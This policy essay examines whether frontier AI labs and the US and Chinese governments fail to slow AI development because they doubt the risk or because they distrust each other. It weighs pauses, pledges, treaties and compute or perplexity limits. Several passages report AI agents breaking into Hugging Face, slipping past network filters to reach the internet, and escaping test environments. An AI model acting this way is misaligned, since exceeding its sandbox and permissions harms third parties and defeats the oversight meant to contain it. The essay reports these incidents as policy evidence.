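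Events partly supported Cimino. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. He suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). But the novelty of pacing does not explain why the draft set such a high bar for blocking a dangerous model.

Hashim suggested that the Trump administration had targeted Anthropic and the company was now trying to protect itself. He quoted Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than it feared the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. If so, the draft is poor evidence that Anthropic doubts the danger, because a lab might be willing to slow down alongside its rivals and still refuse to let the current government enforce the agreement. An agreement would then fail because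 the labs had no enforcer they trusted, even if they trusted each other.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore pass a weak version of Barnett's test, since both now ask for shared restraint in general terms. Neither has yet fought for a specific bill that would slow itself along with its rivals, though Amodei's waiting period comes close. They may think trying would be futile. In September Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). That could explain why a lab asks for little, but not why one would work to weaken audits that a state was ready to adopt.

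### When OpenAI slowed down alone

OpenAI slowed some of its work without waiting for a law. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused research tasks in which its most capable models could execute code or reach the internet, then resumed them one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a longer interruption to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company was also responding to an internal test, which suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to attack well-defended computer systems by itself.

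In September an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). Later that month it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

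| Step | Prompted by | How long | Cost, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold on 18 August | "Great cost and delays" from tighter security, plus about 20% more computing for the work it monitors |
| Paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent reaching the internet | 20 September to 1 October | "A real competitive cost" |
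| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | Planned for October; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | No figure |

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not formally join in. In August it argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But Anthropic also slowed some work for its own reasons. After reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, it disclosed three cases in which its models had escaped a test environment. It then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报.

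There is no clear sign that any rival sped up to exploit OpenAI's August pause, although outsiders probably could not detect a change within two weeks. The pause did not visibly set OpenAI back either, since it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause.

These pauses disprove the claim that no lab can slow down alone, but not the more plausible claim that no lab can do so for long enough to matter. The August and September pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and neither stopped all of OpenAI's research. Shulman expected worried leaders to want a year or two, which is roughly 15 to 30 times as long.

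Both explanations of the race predict short pauses like these. A company that thinks human extinction from AI is a fantasy still does not want its agents breaking into other people's computers, because it could face lawsuits, lose customers and attract regulators. OpenAI's conditions for ending the September pause were fixing the gap and retesting its defences, much as a manufacturer would do with a faulty product.

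Restraint beyond what a lab needs to protect itself would be better evidence of concern for everyone else. In August OpenAI kept its largest run on hold until it had more evidence that the model would be aligned. In September it decided to abandon the run in which the agent had escaped, even though its monitoring had raised an alarm within 15 minutes. It chose to begin a new run with more alignment training. Both decisions wasted time and computing power. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason for each, because businesses would rather buy a model that stays within its instructions.

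Anthropic's steps are easier to interpret because it has said both what it will do alone and what it wants the law to require of everyone. Alone, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve later ones. It wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A collective action problem would produce this gap, because a lab would accept much more restraint if its rivals had to accept it too. A lab that saw no value in slowing down would have no reason to propose the longer wait, unless it expected the proposal to fail and wanted the credit.

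Olle Häggström thought the 14 days were far too few. Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he needs to stop. Häggström assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. The waits would then total 84 days, or 12 to 18 months under the proposed law. The longer total is close to what Shulman described, but only if developers could not use the waiting time to speed up in other ways.

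### Racing in the meantime

Most of what the companies do still speeds up AI development. OpenAI has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure and does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030, according to The Next Web. Axios reported that OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", and Lehane wrote that the company aimed to build automated AI researchers under human supervision. Anthropic went public in the same autumn that Amodei called for slower progress.

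Neither explanation has any trouble with this behaviour, so the useful evidence lies in how each company goes about it.

| Conduct | Why a lab that wants a joint slowdown would do it | Why a lab that does not want one would do it | What would distinguish them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent releases | To keep customers from moving to rivals | To earn revenue and spread AI's benefits | Whether it delays a release when a rival does |
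| Huge spending on data centres | To avoid being left without computing power | Because it expects growth to be worth the risk | Whether it pays for the right to postpone orders |
| Selling shares | To match its rivals' funds | To finance faster growth | Whether it warns investors that it may slow down for safety |
| Using AI to speed up AI research | To stay at the frontier | To reach superintelligence sooner | Whether it supports a binding limit on the practice |

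Data centre contracts may be the most revealing evidence, because a lab signs them before it knows whether anyone will agree to slow down. Suppose a lab could pay 5% more on a $100 billion order for the right to postpone it, and postponing would save $30 billion if a slowdown came. The extra $5 billion is worth paying if the lab thinks the chance of a slowdown is above one in six. A lab that called for a slowdown but never bought such an option would either think a slowdown unlikely or not be planning to join one. Signing inflexible contracts also gives a lab more to lose from an agreement, whatever its leaders originally wanted.

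### Why the executives have not made a deal

In 2026 Katja Grace asked why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all say that AI could be catastrophic, had not agreed to stop. They are rich, powerful and good at getting difficult things done, and Hassabis has won a world team championship in Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Grace thought that if they decided to pause, they could probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to check on one another. China's leader would also have to take part, but she asked what prevented anyone from approaching him.

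One possible answer is that the executives depend on their investors. Other people own or control the companies that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis run, and might replace a leader who stopped delivering progress. But short delays do not seem to provoke them. OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a safety committee that can halt a release, and its chair testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the day it announced its waiting period and a delay to its next model, though investors may have been relieved that the steps were so small.

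The leaders with the most control over their companies are not the keenest to slow down, although we would expect them to be if investors were the main obstacle. Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes at Meta, opposes slowing down. Musk has far more control than Altman or Amodei, but his company has shown no more restraint than theirs. This comparison involves only a few people, but it suggests that the leaders' own wishes also matter.

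Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a private agreement between the companies, but a smaller obstacle to lobbying for a law, which American companies may generally do together. The executives could publish a bill they all supported that limits the pace of AI development and includes a way to enforce the limit. They had an opportunity in early September, when three state legislators called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The labs would negotiate it jointly and third parties would verify it, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Nearly three months later, Altman and Brockman were still proposing that labs agree on limits.

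Distrust is also a plausible reason the companies have not agreed to slow down. Musk helped to found OpenAI with Altman and later took him to court, so he has reason to doubt another deal with him. But people who distrust each other and still want an agreement should be eager for outside checks, and Anthropic's position in Massachusetts fits that description better than OpenAI's or Google's.

The last possibility is that the executives do not believe their own warnings strongly enough, or believe that the danger comes mainly from other labs. Even slight overconfidence can prevent a deal. Suppose two labs could divide control of the future equally, or race for all of it with a 2% chance of destroying everything. A lab that gave itself a 50% chance of winning if nothing went wrong would expect an average share of 49% from racing, and would narrowly prefer to divide control. A lab that put its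 chance at 52% would expect about 51%, and would race. Both labs could easily be that confident, even though their true chances cannot add up to more than 100%.

The timing of OpenAI's change of course suggests that its view of the risk affected its conduct. Between July and September 2026, the company paused some of its training, endorsed bills it had not endorsed before and began to call for standards on when to stop. No rival had promised to slow down with it during those months, but there was new evidence of danger, including a break-in that Altman called the first he had felt "viscerally". If competition alone had kept OpenAI from slowing down, it would have had little reason to change its position, because its rivals were as threatening in September as in June. However, public pressure also grew over the same period, and OpenAI may have been responding partly to that.

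## Whether the United States and China disagree or distrust each other

The American government could end the race between American labs by ordering all of them to slow down. But on 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, according to Axios, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

This has the form of a collective action argument, but a government that would rather both countries raced than both paused could say the same. Bessent did not say which Washington would prefer.

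### Whether Washington would pause if China did

Anyone who fears a Chinese victory as much as Bessent does should find a joint halt attractive. Suppose an official in the worked model puts the chance of catastrophe at only 1% but thinks losing to China would be as bad as a catastrophe, so that L and D are both −9. If the two countries are equally likely to win, this official values the race at about −4 and a joint ban at 0. The official would prefer the race only if the United States had more than a 91% chance of winning it. Bessent may be that confident, but Curtis reports in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* that in April he put the American lead at just three to six months.

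An official who took these warnings literally would offer to negotiate a halt with Beijing. Washington has made no such offer in public, and several of its objections to slowing down would still apply even if China agreed to slow down. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. In November he opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Someone with those views has little reason to want a joint pause, even if inspectors could verify it reliably.

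Another of Trump's reasons is harder to classify. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump met Xi Jinping in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is a collective action argument against rules for American companies alone, which would threaten that leadership. It would be a reason to oppose rules that slowed both countries equally only if Trump thinks the United States has to move fast to stay ahead.

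The US government has shown that it can stop an American model within days if it is worried enough. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, including that of its own foreign employees. Anthropic then withdrew the models from all customers. The government was willing to seriously harm a leading lab's business, but it wanted to keep the models' abilities from foreigners, and it did not stop Anthropic from training new models. The order is therefore better explained by a wish to win the AI race than by a wish to slow it.

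Bessent has been more open than Trump to doing more later. In a speech on 10 November he said that as the technology advanced, so would the need "to engage in new areas of risk management". Those areas might one day include a joint slowdown. In June, however, he had called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Trump's statements are fairly good evidence that he is unconvinced, but Bessent's are compatible with either disagreement or distrust.

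### What Chinese leaders and scholars say

Chinese leaders talk more readily than American leaders about losing control of AI. In Shenzhen in November, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. In July, he had asked for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025, also lists loss of control as a danger.

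None of these statements includes a proposal to slow AI development. A government can keep AI "under human control" by requiring off switches and human approval for important decisions, and still develop it at full speed. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said in May that the two countries should work together to promote the development and governance of AI, according to CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China officially accepts that the danger is real, but its statements don't show whether it meets the conditional-preference test.

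In Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the Chinese scholar Yao Xu and four colleagues at a research centre on AI governance responded directly to the American company's June proposal. They speak for themselves, not for the Chinese government.

Much of the Fudan researchers' commentary is about Anthropic's motives. Three days before it published the proposal, the company had filed confidentially to go public at a valuation close to $1 trillion. The researchers also cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the US National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. They pointed out that Anthropic's two main limits on military use, which rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, mostly protect people in the United States. A Chinese official reading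 this would have good reason to wonder whether a pause would restrain Anthropic's military work too.

Their practical objection is that nobody could check compliance. Inspectors can look for missile silos, but a company can train a model secretly in a private data centre. The American military was also moving AI onto classified networks, where outsiders see even less. The researchers thought that several generations of models would appear while diplomats negotiated, and that no agreement could cover the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups working on AI. Very few of those groups could afford to train a frontier model, though, which weakens the last point.

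These are mainly reasons for distrust. The researchers also wrote that "No state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities". That would be true in both a deadlock and a prisoner's dilemma, where a state restricts itself only in exchange for restraint by others. They argued that companies could not solve the problem without enforcement by states, which leaves room for an agreement between governments. But they also reported that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the AI critic Gary Marcus thought Anthropic had exaggerated how close AI was to improving itself. Anyone who agrees would see less need for a pause, even a verifiable one.

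The same centre was more hopeful about cooperation in general. In a commentary on Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for working with the United States on AI as promising. The two views are compatible, since two countries can exchange warnings and safety methods without either slowing down.

Researchers at Chatham House, a think tank in London, think the United States and China face different obstacles to a treaty. The United States, they say, has no incentive to limit its AI industry by treaty because it hosts most of the leading companies and could regulate them itself. China, they argue, cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training methods. If they are right, the United States mostly sees no need for a treaty, while China may be willing to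 sign one but unable to accept the inspections. But their argument about the United States does not address Bessent's point that regulating American companies does nothing about Chinese ones. And the Chinese government could also use secrecy as an excuse if it simply did not want to slow down.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and AI came up each time.

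| Meeting | What leaders and officials said | What appeared in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The two governments would start talks on AI | China's foreign ministry announced the talks on 19 May |
| Washington, September | They would hold a regular dialogue and warn each other of AI incidents | Both governments published almost identical texts |
| Shenzhen, November | Trump: some "joint guardrails" were needed. Bessent: no major military operation without human involvement | China's account: Xi's call for coordination and human control, and Trump's call for cooperation, with no specific mechanism |

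The September texts contain the firmest commitments. As quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents, with the next exchange due by or in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

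The two texts use different names for the technology. The White House had announced that the leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The difference is trivial, but it is a reason to be careful with other agreements that only one side has described.

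The "joint guardrails" are one example. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump gave no details of them after the Shenzhen meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum guardrails" instead and adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. Without a definition, they could hardly have agreed on a limit to it.

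The military understanding is more specific, but the account of it comes from Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. In 2024, by contrast, the White House published a statement that Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

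Even a written and detailed version of the understanding would not slow AI development, because a rule that a person must approve each attack does not limit how capable the AI becomes. Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Each country also suspects that the other came to the talks because it was losing. Bessent said in May that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). If officials believe this, the talks do little to reassure them,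 because they will see the other side's caution as weakness rather than concern about AI.

### How close the race is

Bessent's argument works only if China could overtake the United States during a pause. His descriptions of the gap vary. A few weeks after estimating it at three to six months, he said China was "trailing substantially", as quoted in IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. In November he said China was probably "many years behind" in making its own AI chips.

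A lead of three to six months would let American labs pause for a few weeks, as OpenAI did with some of its work, with little danger of losing their lead, whatever China did. It would not be enough for a pause of a year or two, which Shulman thought worried leaders would want. Bessent's claim is therefore much stronger against a long unilateral US pause than against a short one.

China's position also affects what it would want from an agreement, because if both countries stopped today, the United States would stay ahead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, within a range of danger levels, the leader prefers to pause and the country behind keeps racing. China could be just as worried as the United States and still reject a freeze that left it in second place.

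How fast China could catch up depends partly on distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On the day Bessent said that China would not pause, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. In July, Bessent had already threatened sanctions if the government found that foreign models were "stealing from our great companies", according to Quartz (2026). Chinese officials defended distillation that month as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

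The dispute makes an agreement harder to reach, since the two governments disagree about whether what Chinese companies already do is cheating. It also gives American labs a reason to share less about their models, including information that would help others make AI safe.

But if the accusation is right, it weakens Bessent's argument. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. A developer that depends on copying stronger models will slow down when those models stop improving, so it could catch up during an American pause but would struggle to get far ahead. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies told Reuters that distillation was only one of several factors. If they are right, an American pause would slow China less.

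### Whether both countries want superintelligence

The usual picture of the race also assumes that both countries have the same goal. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) says that every major American developer is trying to build AGI first, and quotes one observer who sums up the American logic as "a winner-takes-all race". It adds that this gives China a powerful argument in the talks, because American companies are the ones bringing the danger closer.

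The Chinese government has put more emphasis on using AI throughout the economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for AI adoption by people and businesses but none for building superintelligence. Beijing has also signed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones. If it mainly wants AI to be widely used, it would lose little by agreeing not to build superintelligence, and Washington may be racing to build it against a country that is not fully competing.

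Chinese companies may have other plans. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, and DeepSeek has long described AGI as its aim. The Chinese government could probably stop either company but has shown no sign of wanting to. Chatham House's researchers think both countries are motivated by the prospect of AGI or superintelligence, which could give the winner an advantage that no rival could match. The spending figures they cite don't prove this, because data centres can serve ordinary businesses as well as train more powerful models.

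### Disagreement within each country

American politicians give every possible answer to the conditional-preference test. Around the start of September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill that Data for Progress asked voters about. It would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that can both surpass human thinking and resist being shut down, according to Common Dreams. It would also pause other advanced AI whether or not China does the same, so Sanders and Casar in effect answer "yes, even alone". In the poll, 72% of Democrats and 70% of independents supported the bill.

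William Lawrence, then a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, also wanted a pause. He argued that even a 5% chance of disasters such as the release of a bioweapon was too high, and that only the federal government could stop OpenAI and Anthropic from competing.

Others would make a slowdown conditional on China or reject it outright. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, titled its report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), calling for the two governments to discuss a joint approach. At the other extreme, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from the office of Senator Jim Banks, quotes Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, describing the race in those terms. Someone who sees China as a supervillain is unlikely to trust its promises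 and may not want an agreement even if it could be enforced.

Trump's opinion matters far more than the average politician's, because Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to pass the Sanders and Casar bill over a president's veto. In the survey described earlier, national security specialists were more cautious than the Pentagon is in its official strategy, so an administration can be unconvinced while many of its own experts are worried.

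Disagreement in China is harder to see because officials there seldom argue in public. The absence of a Chinese politician like Sanders is therefore weak evidence that nobody in the Chinese government wants to slow down. Chinese scholars are sometimes openly critical. A commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing criticized China for not publicly setting out a clear agenda for the talks, which let the United States shape much of the discussion. It also argued that the Hugging Face break-in had made regular communication more important.

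### What would show that a government is blocked

A government that would pause if its rival did can say so in advance. Congress could pass a law that halts the largest American training runs if China verifiably halts its own. If Bessent is right about China, it will never do so, and the law will cost American companies nothing. An official who still opposed the law would have to say whether they objected to the method of verification or to the pause itself. Either answer would be more informative than anything the administration has said so far.

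For China, the most useful evidence would be whether it makes a counter-proposal on inspections. If Beijing refuses to let foreigners see model weights only because it fears espionage, it should be willing to suggest checks that do not reveal them. If it rejected every proposed check and suggested none of its own, its concern about secrecy would look more like an excuse.

Spending on the means of verification before any agreement exists would also be a good sign, because a government that never intended to slow down would have little use for them. So would an honest report through the new incident channel. A government would be embarrassed to tell its rival that one of its labs had lost control of a model, so it would probably do this only if it took the shared danger seriously. Routine meetings and general statements about human control are easier, and a government could continue both while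 racing as fast as it can.

New evidence of danger could also distinguish between the explanations. If Washington became willing to pause after a serious accident, even though China had promised nothing new, the main obstacle was probably doubt about the risk. If it became willing only after China accepted inspections, the main obstacle was probably distrust. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where either could ask the other directly about a pause.

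## Remedies if the obstacle is coordination

If most developers and governments would accept a joint slowdown, they need an arrangement that makes one possible. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps, so the agreement must be enforced with penalties large enough to make racing unattractive. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to comply as long as the others do, so it needs only assurance, through good evidence, that they are complying.

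In the worked model with a 5% risk of catastrophe, a developer that races against a restrained rival gets 0.50, and one that keeps to a ban gets 0. The expected penalty for racing therefore has to exceed half the value of winning. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed the full value of winning. A fine is unlikely to be large enough, because a lab that expects to build superintelligence may value winning at more than everything it owns. Enforcement against such a lab would mean stopping the training run.

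Early detection can deter cheating without a penalty. If the rival resumes as soon as it learns of a breach, in time to compete on equal terms, the cheat gets −0.21 if inspectors catch it and 0.50 if they don't. Cheating is then not worthwhile once inspectors catch about 70% of breaches. Milder agreements are easier to keep because cheats gain less by breaking them. If the agreement is a pause followed by a safe race, which is worth 0.25 to each developer, catching 35% is enough.

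At a 20% risk, a developer does not want to race alone, and it needs to be only about 38% confident that its rival will hold back before it holds back too. Inspectors are still useful, but they don't need the power to punish anyone.

### Laws, pledges and antitrust

A law that binds every developer in a country changes the incentives for all of them. A lab no longer has to trust its domestic rivals to slow down, because they face the same penalty if they don't. The law also constrains labs that don't want to slow down, which may include Meta, and start-ups that hope to profit when others do.

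The weakness of a US-only pause is that foreign developers can ignore it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days after each frontier model. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, two or three of these waits would use up the six months.

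A lab can avoid being the only one to stop by making its promise conditional. Suppose two labs can sign a pledge that takes effect only if both sign. At a 20% risk, a lab that signs gets 0 if its rival also signs and the −1.60 of an ordinary race if it doesn't. A lab that refuses gets −1.60 either way, so signing is worthwhile even if the lab has no confidence in its rival. At a 5% risk, signing is still worthwhile, since a ban is worth 0 and a race −0.21, but the pledge would need enforcement to survive. At 1%, a lab would refuse, because it values the race at 0.16. Such a pledge would test whether labs prefer a joint stop to a race, as long as enough rivals had signed for one more signature to matter.

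With more than two labs, someone has to decide how many signatures bring the pledge into force. For six labs that are each 80% likely to sign, as in the earlier example, requiring five signatures instead of six raises the chance of success from 26% to 66%. But it also lets one lab keep racing, which might not matter if that lab is years behind but would probably wreck the agreement if it is the leader. It would be better to name the labs whose signatures are essential, though naming too many is also a mistake. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only after 44 named countries ratify it, and decades later several still had not.

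Labs that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. An exemption for safety agreements would remove that danger. At a 5% risk, each lab gains only 0.21 from joint restraint, so an expected loss from lawsuits above 0.21 would prevent a deal. At a 20% risk, each lab gains 1.60 and would accept a larger expected loss.

Labs could also use an antitrust exemption as cover for a cartel. Congress could reduce that risk by exempting only published, regulator-approved agreements about training and safety testing, and by excluding agreements on prices and wages. An exemption lets labs cooperate but gives them no new reason to, so it helps only those that already want an agreement.

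In September 2026, five state legislators called on all frontier labs to establish the jointly negotiated, independently verifiable "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for new laws (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted the labs to cooperate until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress in capabilities. They did not intend the framework to replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

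The statement proposes no penalties, so its framework would suit a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma. It also doesn't specify a pace, a way to measure progress, or the verifiers, and it doesn't mention antitrust law. The labs would have to settle all of this before the framework could reassure anyone.

### Evaluators and chips

The evidence that a lab is keeping its word may also help its rivals catch up. Outside evaluators working inside the lab can reduce this problem by examining the evidence and publishing only their conclusions.

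METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example. Anthropic let METR see internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up its research, but kept the right to redact anything nonpublic. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster.

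A rival reading the assessment therefore has to trust METR's judgement. That may be enough to reassure the rival, but it would be a weak basis for punishing a lab. METR also wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

Computing power is easier to check than research. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and an inspector can count them without learning how a lab trains its models. But counting chips does not show whether they are being used to train a more capable model, test a safety method or answer customers' questions.

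Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, proposed limiting only the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. A workable definition of this use must slow progress even if companies relabel their work to get around it, and experts must mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet these conditions but leave no computing power free for safety research or customers. Westover and Sheffield exempted some kinds of work, but preferred to count too much rather than too little.

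### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence until it can be built safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body. The main limits depend on how many calculations a developer uses to train a model.

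| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approved methods only, with written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

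The upper limit is about a third of the training used for DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues considered close to the state of the art in August 2025. They set it this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

To verify the limits, governments would locate AI chips. They would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in declared facilities open to inspectors. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. At full capacity, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to be exempt would be of little use for prohibited training.

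The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They make an exception because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in just over four years, and nobody would be monitoring it. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to check that these people were not doing it.

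Enforcement would start with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting a forbidden project by other means. If a country kept breaking the rules, its chips would be easier to disable because their locations would be known. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them.

This design suits a prisoner's dilemma between governments that distrust each other. Governments in a stag hunt might need only the chip registers and inspections. The draft partly addresses China's reported reluctance to expose model weights. Inspectors could not remove data from a training site, but the technical body could demand a copy of any model trained under its supervision. Those models would be well behind the frontier, so the copies would reveal less than a leading lab's weights would.

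Scher and colleagues describe worried developers as stuck in a collective action problem. But they also write that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was concerned enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. So on their account, disagreement about risk was an obstacle to the treaty even before distrust became one. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding the treaty's other measures as political support grows.

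### What to measure

Scher and colleagues would rather limit AI's abilities than the computing power used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Computing power serves as a substitute because developers can measure it in advance, but better algorithms are making it less reliable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

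*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposed a different measure. When a language model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the tokens that actually come next. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, where lower is better. They measure it after pretraining, when the model has learned from a huge collection of text but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

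OpenAI tests its models on some of its own code, which it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5's loss on this code was about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7). Models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1).

Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He expects more transformative ones at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.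 Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, noted that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

The labs may have little time to agree on a remedy. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the older rate, but takes less than five months at the newer one.

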